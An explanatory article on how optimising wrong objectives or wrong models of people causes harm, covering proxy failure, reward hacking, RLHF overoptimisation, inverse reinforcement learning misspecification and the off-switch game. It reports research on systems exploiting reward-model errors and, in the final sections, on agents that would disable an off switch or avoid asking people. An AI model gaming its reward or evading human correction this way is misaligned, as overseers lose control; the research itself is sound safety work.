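# Harms from optimising mis-specified models of people and tasks

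## Objectives, proxies and models, and how each can be wrong

A system that searches for the best way to reach a goal can do harm when the goal differs from what people want, or when the system plans with a false picture of those people or the world. Economists, statisticians, biologists and AI researchers have all studied parts of this problem, mostly under different names. They all study optimisers, which are processes that search among options for the one that scores highest on some measure. A trained AI model, a route planner and a ministry that pays bonuses by a fixed rule can all be optimisers.

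For example, a system might book restaurants for a user who rates each evening from one to five stars. The user wants a good evening, which depends on the food, the company, the noise, the bill and the journey home. That is the true objective, whether or not anyone could write it down. The stars are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that objective. The system's policy is the rule that turns a request into a booking, and its reward function turns each outcome into a number, in this case the star rating. In reinforcement learning, the system tries bookings, receives the ratings, and shifts its policy towards whatever scored well.

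No user will grade the many thousands of trial bookings that such training may need. Developers therefore collect a smaller set of judgements, often comparisons such as "this evening was better than that one", and train a second model to predict them. This reward model then scores the trial bookings in the user's place. Developers of language models do the same with written answers and call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

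The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions lie. For distributions g and f it is the average of log(g/f) over draws from g. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. In RLHF it works as a leash on the policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual training target, which in words is:

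average reward-model score − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is often the model as it stood before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly the new policy is penalised for departing from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, justifies the penalty by noting that a policy that maximises only the learned score may exploit the reward model's errors. The booking system books much as it did before if β is large, but when β is near zero it books wherever the reward model predicts the most stars, including places unlike any the user has graded.

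KL from the starting policy also gives a rough measure of optimisation pressure, meaning how far the search has moved from ordinary behaviour towards the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared reinforcement learning with the simpler method of generating several answers and keeping the best-scoring one. It found that the two methods increase KL at different rates, so equal KL does not mean equal pressure.

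### Errors in the objective

Econometricians were writing about "specification errors" by the 1950s. Theil's *Specification Errors and the Estimation of Economic Relationships* (1957) started from the "maintained hypothesis", the general framework that an analyst takes for granted while estimating or testing everything else. In that tradition, a specification error is a wrongly formed equation. The textbook chapter *Specification and Measurement Error* gives the example of an economist who explains income by schooling and leaves out ability. The estimated effect of schooling then absorbs part of the effect of ability. The bias equals the effect of ability on income, times the covariance of schooling and ability, divided by the variance of schooling, so it would be zero if schooling and ability were uncorrelated.

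In AI, "specification error" means a difference between the objective a system receives and the true objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) uses it this way. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, mention an older sense of the term in an endnote and set it aside. They distinguish what the designer wants (the ideal specification), what the designer writes down (the design specification) and what the system does (the revealed specification). Specification error is the gap between the ideal and design specifications. Bad behaviour alone does not prove such a gap, because a system can also fail to learn or carry out a sound objective.

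A gap between the specified score and the true value does not always matter. Suppose the user takes one star off every restaurant's rating. The ratings are all wrong, but they still lead to the right choices because the order of the restaurants hasn't changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states more generally that the specified score and the true value rank all policies the same way if the score equals the true value multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

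They also prove a bound for errors that do change the ranking. Suppose the stars never differ from the true worth of an evening by more than half a star, at any restaurant in the city. Then the top-graded restaurant is at most one star worse than the best one, however extensive the search. The best restaurant's grade is at most half a star below its true worth, the top-graded restaurant's grade is at least as high, and its true worth is at most half a star below that grade. But the bound requires the error to be small at every restaurant, and an error that looks small across the places the user has tried may be large at places that only a determined search would turn up.

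### Errors in the model

A system that learns from people needs a human model, which is an assumption about how their choices or ratings relate to what they want or will do. It also needs a world model, which predicts the results of each action. Either model can be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data.

Maximum likelihood, the standard method of estimation, picks the settings that make the observed data most probable. The classical results about it assume that the truth is somewhere in the model. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) examines what happens without that assumption, a question White credits Robert Berk and Peter Huber with raising first. White showed that, under some technical conditions, the estimate still converges to a definite limit, which is the member of the model closest to the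 truth in KL divergence.

The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) sketch why. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of a setting θ approaches a term that depends only on the true distribution, minus the KL divergence from that distribution to the model at θ. Only the divergence changes with θ, so maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising the divergence.

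The booking system's human model is misspecified. It assumes that the user has one preferred hour for dinner, with bell-shaped scatter around it, but the user eats at around six on weekdays and around nine at weekends. The closest such curve is centred on the average, about 6:51, which doesn't suit the user on any evening. More data can't correct this error and only makes the estimate settle, so that it varies around 6:51 after ten evenings and stays there after ten thousand. A model that allowed for two preferred hours might give an equally poor estimate after three evenings, but more data would correct it. White also showed that the standard statistical tests become invalid under misspecification, so the system's confidence may be misleading too.

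But 6:51 is correct for anyone who needs only the average dinner time. White likewise says only that the estimate may or may not be right for the particular quantity of interest.

This result applies to reward models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a reward model generally cannot represent real human judgement exactly, whatever its settings. Training on more comparisons therefore moves the model towards the best fit it can achieve, averaged over the kinds of answer that people compared. This gives little assurance that the model is accurate on other kinds of answer, which strong optimisation tends to produce.

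### Proxy failure

A system can have a specification error or a misspecified model without harming anyone, whereas proxy failure happens when an optimiser pursues the proxy. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell et al., 2024) opens with an example from colonial Hanoi. In 1902, French officials who feared plague paid a bounty for each dead rat, and later for each tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Rats without tails began to appear in the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some people farmed rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

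John and colleagues say that pressure towards such outcomes arises when two conditions both hold: rewards or selection depend on the proxy, and there are ways to raise the proxy that bypass the goal. A booking system, for example, might get higher star ratings by choosing evenings when the user is in a generous mood. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring highly by means the designers did not intend. Nobody has to plan it, because a blind search that keeps whatever scores well will sooner or later keep things that score well for the wrong reason.

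This pressure does not always make a proxy useless. Some proxies are tied so closely to the goal that nobody can fake them, and others, such as school grades, inflate but still carry information. John and colleagues argue that divergence stays limited where the body setting the target is also under pressure, as a firm is when it can lose its customers. They use "proxy failure" for any divergence, even partial, between proxy and goal. For questions of harm, a stricter definition is more useful, in which pursuing the proxy makes things worse by the true objective than they were at the start, or than they would have been under a milder pursuit. The Hanoi case meets this stricter definition on either comparison.

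The best-known name for this family of problems is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own claim was narrower. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes it as saying that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that these regularities are real, not flukes in the data, but depend on the institutions in force when people gathered the figures. The original law predicts only that a relationship will weaken, not that the people who relied on it will end up worse off than before.

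### Three routes to harm

**A wrong human model can produce a wrong objective.** A user keeps choosing a nearby noodle bar on Thursdays because they are tired. A system that assumes choices reveal taste will score noodles highly and book the noodle bar even for an anniversary dinner. The person giving the instructions can also be mistaken. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) assumes that people propose the reward function they believe will, when maximised, bring about what they expect. If they misunderstand the system's surroundings, the reward they propose can be wrong even though they know what they want. In one of the paper's examples, no reward function would both lead to the outcome the person wants and look correct to that person.

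Either error can occur without the other. A developer may know that the user hates noise and still leave noise out of the objective because nobody publishes noise levels. Conversely, a crude model of how the user chooses may still rank the restaurants correctly, in which case the objective derived from it does no harm.

**A wrong objective under optimisation can produce proxy failure.** *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that this holds even with perfect learning and unlimited data, so the fault does not lie in the system's knowledge. It may still do no damage. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small case with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y), which count equally. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The proxy counts happiness alone. Pushing it to the maximum drives beauty to zero and happiness to about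 4.25. Anyone who began with three units of each has dropped from a total of 6 to 4.25. Anyone who began with two of each has risen from 4 to 4.25 and is slightly better off, though the best possible total was about 6.6. In another of Neth's cases the proxy again ignores one good, but the other is worth twice as much per unit and costs the same, so maximising the proxy lands on the best state there is. (Theorems on incomplete objectives work out when such luck must run out.)

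A misspecified model can fit past data well and still lead a system to a bad choice. Suppose a user has rated meals costing between £10 and £40 a head, and gave more stars to the more expensive ones. A straight line fits those ratings, but a system that maximises the predicted rating books a meal at £300, where the line no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency: the simplification was harmless within the observed range, but selecting on the simplified measure moved the system outside it.

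**A system with the right objective can still choose badly if its model of the world is wrong.** For example, a system that knows exactly what the user enjoys but relies on last year's opening hours might send a party of four to a restaurant that is closed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats this as a separate class of accident, in which the system would have behaved correctly had its beliefs been perfect. The error does no harm if it concerns a restaurant the system would not have chosen anyway, such as a steakhouse for a vegetarian.

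Searching harder can also make this kind of error worse. When a system ranks a thousand restaurants by predicted enjoyment, the top one is likely to be good, but its prediction is also likely to be too high. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same statistical effect for any imperfect measure, where selecting for high scores also selects for the error in them. In this respect, a predicted value behaves like a proxy even when the objective is correct.

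### Why superhuman ability is not required

Harm can arise by any of these routes whether or not the optimiser is more capable than people. The rat farmers of Hanoi needed only ordinary ingenuity to exploit a bounty scheme, and the system that chose 6:51 simply took an average. The amount of harm depends on how large the error is among the options the search reaches, how strong the optimisation is, and what people have allowed the system to do.

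A booking system that only makes suggestions wastes a few seconds when it errs, because the user can say no, but one with access to the user's credit card wastes money. If ten million people use the system, one mistaken assumption about tired diners produces ten million slightly wrong schedules, and the errors don't cancel out because they are all in the same direction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that an AI system can occupy a consequential role without outperforming people across the board, and that widely shared models can produce correlated errors. Neth likewise names heavy optimisation pressure and the scale of deployment as the two reasons proxy failure matters especially for AI. Rudner and Toner worry most about misspecifications that stay hidden in testing and appear only over long periods or at large scale.

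*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead places the danger in highly capable systems. It argues that when a system's objective rewards outcomes, avoiding catastrophe requires limiting the system's capability, and that the right limits would still leave it useful. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because that paper is about catastrophe, and everyday harm, even on a large scale, requires much less capability. Sienicki and Sienicki say that their own point does not show that current or moderately capable systems could cause extinction or anything comparably permanent.

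Greater capability can reduce some errors and make others more harmful. A better system is more likely to have the right opening hours, but also more likely to discover that the user gives five stars to almost anything on payday, which a weaker system would miss. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* warns that progress in optimisation, without matching progress in avoiding or correcting specification errors, will amplify the harm. This warning applies less to errors in the world model, which greater capability may reduce.

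## Proofs and simulations about inferring wants from a wrong model of behaviour

Developers who can't write down what makes a good evening can instead have the booking system infer it from what the user does, which is called reward inference. When the evidence is a series of actions, researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it infers a reward function from behaviour, while reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function. Inferring a reward from behaviour always requires a human model, and the booking system's model led it to interpret the tired user's Thursday noodles as a taste for noodles.

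Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of IRL. If the goal is to copy an expert driver, a reward function that is wrong about what the driver cares about can be harmless, as long as it reproduces the driving. Finding out what a person wants requires the right reward function, because someone may then optimise it in situations where nobody has seen the person act.

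### The usual human model

The crudest human model assumes that people always take the best available action. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely but any action can happen:

probability of action a = exp(β × Q(a)) ÷ (sum of exp(β × Q(b)) over every available action b)

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine-tenths of its value. The constant β sets how reliably the person picks well. Choices are completely random at β = 0 and approach perfection as β grows (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*). If two restaurants are worth 2 and 1 to the person, the better one gets 50% of the bookings at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5.

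This model treats mistakes as random slips, so it leads to wrong inferences when a person makes the same mistake every time. Chan and colleagues give the example of a short-sighted person on a grid of ice, with one reward nearby and another further away. The person doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider the distant reward, and walks to the near one. A far-sighted person would do that only if the distant reward were not much larger, so a system that assumes foresight infers that the distant reward is not worth much more than the near one.

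A hypothetical example shows how quickly this inference goes wrong. Suppose the near reward is worth 1 and the distant one 4, with β = 1 and no discounting. A far-sighted person would choose the near reward about 5% of the time, or 73% of the time if the distant reward were worth nothing. An observer who assumes the person is far-sighted would therefore treat one walk to the near reward as favouring a worthless distant reward over the true value by 15 to 1, and three walks as favouring it by more than 3,600 to 1. In fact the walks are no evidence about the distant reward, because the person observed would have taken them whatever it was worth.

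Chan and colleagues tested many such biases on simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check what a system infers about it. They altered the standard planning equation one piece at a time, changing things such as how far ahead the person looks, how much luck they expect, and how they weigh losses against gains. A system that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality sometimes did worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Identifying the right kind of bias often helped a great deal, even when the system misjudged how strong the bias was.

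A bias can make people's wants easier to infer if the system models it correctly. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed, so the system learned almost nothing about which of four reward settings was the true one. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching this driver removed about half of the system's uncertainty.

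### Good predictions with the wrong wants

A developer can check whether a system predicts what a real person does, but not whether it has the right reward function. Steinhardt and Evans argued in a 2017 essay that predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether the reward function is right. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but two small mistakes about how the person pursues it would make it less accurate than the wrong model.

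They also ran the inference on an invented case. Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed that she plans well apart from random noise. After six days of watching her relax, a system using this model was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. When she finally did the work, its estimate went back to roughly where it had started, because it could explain the whole sequence only by treating her as very erratic. A second model allowed for the possibility that she gives too much weight to whatever is immediate. A system using it never became confident that she didn't care.

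The first system would have been dangerous on day six, when it had high confidence in a wrong conclusion and might have cancelled her reminders.

False beliefs cause the same trouble. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk.

One objection is that a good enough predictor would notice finer details, since people who study to pass an exam presumably go about it differently from people who study for fun. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable, but they point out that linguists once expected models built on grammatical structure to predict text best, and models that ignored grammar did better. Their argument shows only that training a system to predict behaviour creates no strong pressure to infer people's wants correctly, so a better predictor might still do so.

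Even perfect prediction would not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that the system already knows what a person would do in every situation. They divide the person into a reward function R and a planner p, which is the rule that turns wants into behaviour, mistakes included. The system sees only the combined result, p(R). Two very different people can then look identical:

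- Loves noodles, and always picks what they like best: orders noodles.
- Hates noodles, and always picks what they like least: orders noodles.

Any behaviour that a planner p produces from a reward function R can also be explained by the opposite reward, −R. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour regardless of the reward.

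Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple hypotheses, the usual way scientists get rid of silly ones, doesn't rule out the noodle-hater. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs makes a program barely longer, so the true account and its opposite are about equally simple. Some useless accounts are simpler still, such as "this person wants nothing and just acts like this". A realistic account has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. They argue that these details make the realistic account longer, though they state that step as a conjecture. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen account short.

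They conclude that IRL needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake. No amount of data about behaviour can supply these assumptions, and neither can a more powerful learner. People read each other's wants fairly well, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

In practice, every IRL system starts with an assumption like this. One is Boltzmann rationality, which rules out the noodle-hater. But people aren't Boltzmann-rational, so developers need to know how wrong a model of human behaviour can be before the inferred reward becomes useless.

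### How accurate the human model has to be

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports both discouraging and encouraging results about inferring wants from a wrong model of behaviour. It describes the reward function by a set of numbers, θ, and measures the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred θ. It measures the model error as the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

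The paper's Theorem 2 is a negative result for any environment with continuous actions. Whatever human model the system assumes and whatever data it has seen, a person could exist whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but for whom the error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible error.

In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the parameter θ describes their preference. A person with θ near 0 likes low numbers, and one with θ near 1 likes high numbers. This person's θ is near 0, but they greatly overvalue a range of numbers right beside 1. The range is so narrow that their overall choice probabilities hardly differ from the model's. If the only recorded choice happens to be 1, the system infers that θ is near 1.

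The construction works by putting the person's quirk exactly where the data fall. Hong and colleagues reasonably think this is unlikely in practice, since a quirk that narrow would seldom produce the recorded choice.

The good news is Theorem 3, which puts a ceiling on the error:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL(person's real policy ‖ assumed policy)

The expectation on the left is over the data sets the person might produce. The average on the right is over situations, weighted by how often the person meets them. Halving the model error halves the upper bound, so work on better human models brings steady gains.

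The theorem requires both policies to be "strongly log-concave" in θ. When θ is a single number, this means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again as θ rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

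Hong and colleagues found a simple case where this seemingly harmless condition fails. On a three-by-three grid, moving up from the centre is worth either θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Moving up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of moving up therefore falls and then rises as θ increases, so the theorem does not apply.

Even where the condition holds, the guarantee can be weak. For example, suppose someone makes a Boltzmann-rational choice between two restaurants, with β = 1 and θ as the difference in their value. If θ must lie between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2, and for a model error of 0.01 the guarantee limits the expected squared error to about 0.1. If θ can lie anywhere from −5 to 5, c drops to about 0.007 and the limit rises to about 3. This happens because someone with a strong preference chooses the same way nearly every time, so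 their choices give little information about how strong the preference is.

Hong and colleagues also show that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but the constant of proportionality can be very large. Their grid environments have five possible moves and a goal worth 3, and the system assumes a discount factor of 0.98. If the person's actual discount factor is 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of up to 500, which is too high to be a useful limit.

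The experiments are more reassuring than the proofs. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often chance would push them off course. They also simulated players of Lunar Lander, a computer game about steering a craft onto a landing pad, who misjudged the physics or were still learning. In every case, small errors in the model of behaviour went with small errors in the inferred reward.

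They then collected games from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players and used it as the "true" human. As they blended more of this policy into the assumed model, which began as near-perfect play, the system's estimate of the landing pad's location steadily improved.

This evidence is encouraging but narrow. In each experiment the system had to infer a single number, and the blend moved the assumed model directly towards the right answer. A real developer who improves a human model may fix one bias but leave another. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on Theorem 3 where its condition fails could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing.

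### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measure reward error. Suppose a user's rewards are 0.01 for noodles and −0.01 for pizza, and the system infers the reverse. The inferred rewards are close to the true ones, but the system will book the wrong restaurant every time. Skalse and Abate also point out that Theorem 3 assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, when usually many fit equally well.

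In an earlier paper, Skalse and Abate studied how reward functions rank policies. They covered three standard models of behaviour: optimal choice, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy, in which people seek reward but also get a bonus for varying their choices. For each model, they worked out which departures from it still lead to the right answer, given unlimited data.

| Human model the system assumes | Errors that still leave the best policies right | Errors that still leave the whole ranking of policies right |
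|---|---|---|
| People always choose optimally | None | None (the ranking is out of reach even if the model is correct) |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if people take the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β only |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. A system that assumes a β twice the true value will infer rewards half their true size, but rank them correctly. In the middle column, Boltzmann rationality also tolerates many kinds of error, as long as people still choose the best action more often than any other. The short-sighted walker on the ice doesn't meet this condition, because their most frequent choice is wrong.

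None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor, or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, as they had presumed it would in 2023. Their measure of the distance between two reward functions is 0 when both rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 for most unrelated pairs. However small the error in the discount factor, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

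Suppose a person can either take £1 now, or pay £180 now and get £200 back a year later, and that they discount by a factor of 0.9 a year. The deposit scheme is worth −180 + 0.9 × 200 = 0 to them, so they prefer the £1. A second person also wants the £1 but doesn't care about either payment in the scheme, so the scheme is worth 0 to them too and they make the same choices. If a system plans with an assumed discount factor of 0.91, the scheme is worth £2 to the first person and nothing to the second. By that calculation the system should sign up only the first person, but it can't tell from their behaviour which person is which.

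Wrong assumptions about the consequences of actions cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery floor, on which someone who tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One walker might value each of these moves at 1, while another might value moving straight right at −1 and each diagonal at 2. Both get 1 on average from trying to go right, so they behave identically. A system that assumes the floor is dry will treat trying to go right as always moving straight right, which the first walker values at 1 and the second at −1.

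These results differ from those of Hong and colleagues, who found that small errors in the discount factor did little damage. Much of the difference comes from the reward functions allowed in each case. The deposit example needs payments about two hundred times larger than the £1 at stake, and they would have to be ten times larger still if the error were ten times smaller. In the grid experiments the only unknown was the value of one goal, so no such scheme was possible.

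Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out strange reward functions might make the inference work, as long as the true one isn't ruled out too. There is a real risk that it would be, because people do accept great hardship now for large benefits later. For example, the wants of someone who studies for years to enter a profession are rather like the deposit scheme.

A system can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack on the same shelf. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packs, it infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

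Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on four grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they knew of, and the robot interpreted it against a different list of routes. They measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list. In every type of case the median loss was zero, but the averages varied widely:

- When both lists contained the best route, the average loss was close to zero, and some errors even helped.
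- When the person didn't know the best route, and the robot's list contained everything the person knew of and more, the average loss was 0.23.
- When the person didn't know the best route, and the robot's list also left out some of the routes they did know, the average loss was 2.06 and the worst was nearly 25.

In the last case, the system can infer the opposite of what the user wants. Suppose that only two restaurants have a table, both of them loud, and the user picks the less loud one. The booking system's list of restaurants with tables omits the louder one and wrongly includes several quiet places. The user has chosen the loudest restaurant on that list, so the system infers that they love noise.

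Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. In their simulations, the robot lost far less from this kind of error than from the kind that reverses the inference, although the peanut robot made this error and drew the wrong conclusion. They drew most of the lists of options at random, but real people don't choose which options to consider that way. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, which is a more natural habit, and the robot lost 0.67.

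### One reward model for many people

So far the evidence has come from one person at a time. Developers of language models usually pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward model to all of them. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score u:

probability that people prefer answer a to answer b = exp(u(a)) ÷ (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. It treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's inconsistency.

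Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students on low incomes. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly improves the chatbot for most users but seriously harms poorer students, who need the information to work out how to pay for college.

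Suppose that 80% of the users are well off and gain 1 unit each when the chatbot leaves the grants out, while the other 20%, the poorer students, lose 20 units each. This makes users worse off by 3.2 units on average. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, the answer without the grants wins 80% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it about 1.4 higher than the answer that includes them. The scores would be the same if the poorer students lost 2,000 units each, because a comparison records only which answer someone prefers, not how much it matters to them.

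If people choose with some noise, the comparisons contain a little of this information, because people with mild preferences choose less consistently. With Boltzmann-rational users at β = 1, the answer without the grants wins only 58% of comparisons. If the majority gained half a unit each rather than one, that answer would win just under 50%, and the chatbot would keep the grants in. But the poorer students can never count for more than their 20% of the comparisons, however badly they need to know about the grants.

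Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on a third. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 60% of the time. But B beats C every time, while A beats C only 60% of the time, so B gets the higher score. The system therefore learns to favour B if the developers include C in the comparisons, and A if they leave it out.

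Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences to steer the reward model. In the last example, A's supporters could lift A above B by claiming to prefer C to B.

Asking people for numerical ratings would avoid part of the problem, because the standard way of fitting a model to ratings recovers the average value of each answer. This approach would work only if a 7 from one person means the same as a 7 from another.

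The same theorem applies to a single user whose wants depend on something the system doesn't record. For example, if a user eats at six on weekdays and nine at weekends, and the system ignores the date, the user's data look like data from two people who want to eat at different times.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range can reveal a hidden disagreement. They tested the model on a data set in which some raters judged answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and it detected the conflict without being given information about it. When they also lowered the scores of answers with a wide range, the model became much less likely to prefer harmful answers that users had obtained by exploiting the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

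## Machines that stay uncertain about the objective, when their model of people is wrong

A booking system that has wrongly inferred that a user loves noise does harm because it acts as if the inference were certain. One proposed remedy is for the system to treat everything it receives, including a written reward function, as evidence about the true objective. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible objectives, and when the best action differs between them, it acts cautiously or asks the user. But the system needs a model of people to interpret the evidence they provide, so this remedy can also fail if that model is wrong.

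### Treating the stated objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to reward functions that designers write by hand. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. If the robot meets lava and takes her reward function literally, it drives through whenever that is the shortest way.

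Their method assumes that Alice is a fairly good designer for the map she had in mind:

probability that she writes a given reward function ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces on the training map)

The constant β sets how good a designer she is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer, from the function she wrote, which true objectives she might have had. An objective that penalises lava and one that rewards it give the same scores on a map without lava, so her function is equally good evidence for both. The robot learns that dirt is better than grass, but stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

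This uncertainty makes no difference if the robot maximises average reward. Suppose that crossing a square of lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10, all equally likely, and that going round is worth −2. The average value of crossing is 0, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot draw a sample of possible reward functions and choose the route with the best worst case. The worst case for crossing is −10, so the robot goes round.

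The tests used simulated maps that were 5% lava, after training maps that had none. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than the literal one. It also coped with a form of reward hacking in which two sensors had always agreed during training, but lava now gave a target reading on one and a grass reading on the other. The robot went to a target that registered as a target on both sensors. In a harder test, it had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square, and it still tended to avoid lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as a target.

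The robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method requires the candidate objectives to include one close to the true objective, and it assumes that Alice's mistakes are random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of designers with systematic biases to later work.

### Why an uncertain system gains by asking

A system can ask about what it is unsure of instead of avoiding it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. This is an assistance game, in which both players try to maximise the person's reward but only the person knows what it is. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is an early version of this kind of game.

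Suppose the booking system is about to pay for a non-refundable table. It puts a 70% probability on the table being worth 10 to the user, and 30% on it being worth −15.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Book at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Ask a user who always decides correctly | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

Asking gains 4.5 because the user stops the booking whenever it would be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, asking is never worse, and it is strictly better when the system is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

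Real users make mistakes. If this one decides wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 7 − 11.5e, which beats booking at once as long as e is below about 39%. If the system were 95% sure that the table was a good choice, that limit would drop to about 7%. A system with no doubt would do worse by asking anyone who ever makes a mistake. This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

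They also derived a general formula for a system whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × (how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the system's best guess)

More uncertainty therefore makes the system more willing to wait, but a system that is less sure than its evidence warrants becomes less useful. In the simulations, this loss was greater when the system had more actions to choose from. The result also assumes that the person is the only source of information about the objective. If there are other sources, the system might do better to disable the switch, learn from them and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds the conditions that the uncertainty must be well founded and the system's model of people must be correct.

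### What a wrong human model does to the incentive

The 39% limit applies to the error rate the system assumes. If the user errs 5% of the time but the system assumes 45%, it books without asking and earns 2.5 on average, when asking would have earned about 6.4. In simulations reported in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), an agent that expected people to give the wrong instruction more often than the right one preferred not to ask, however uncertain it was.

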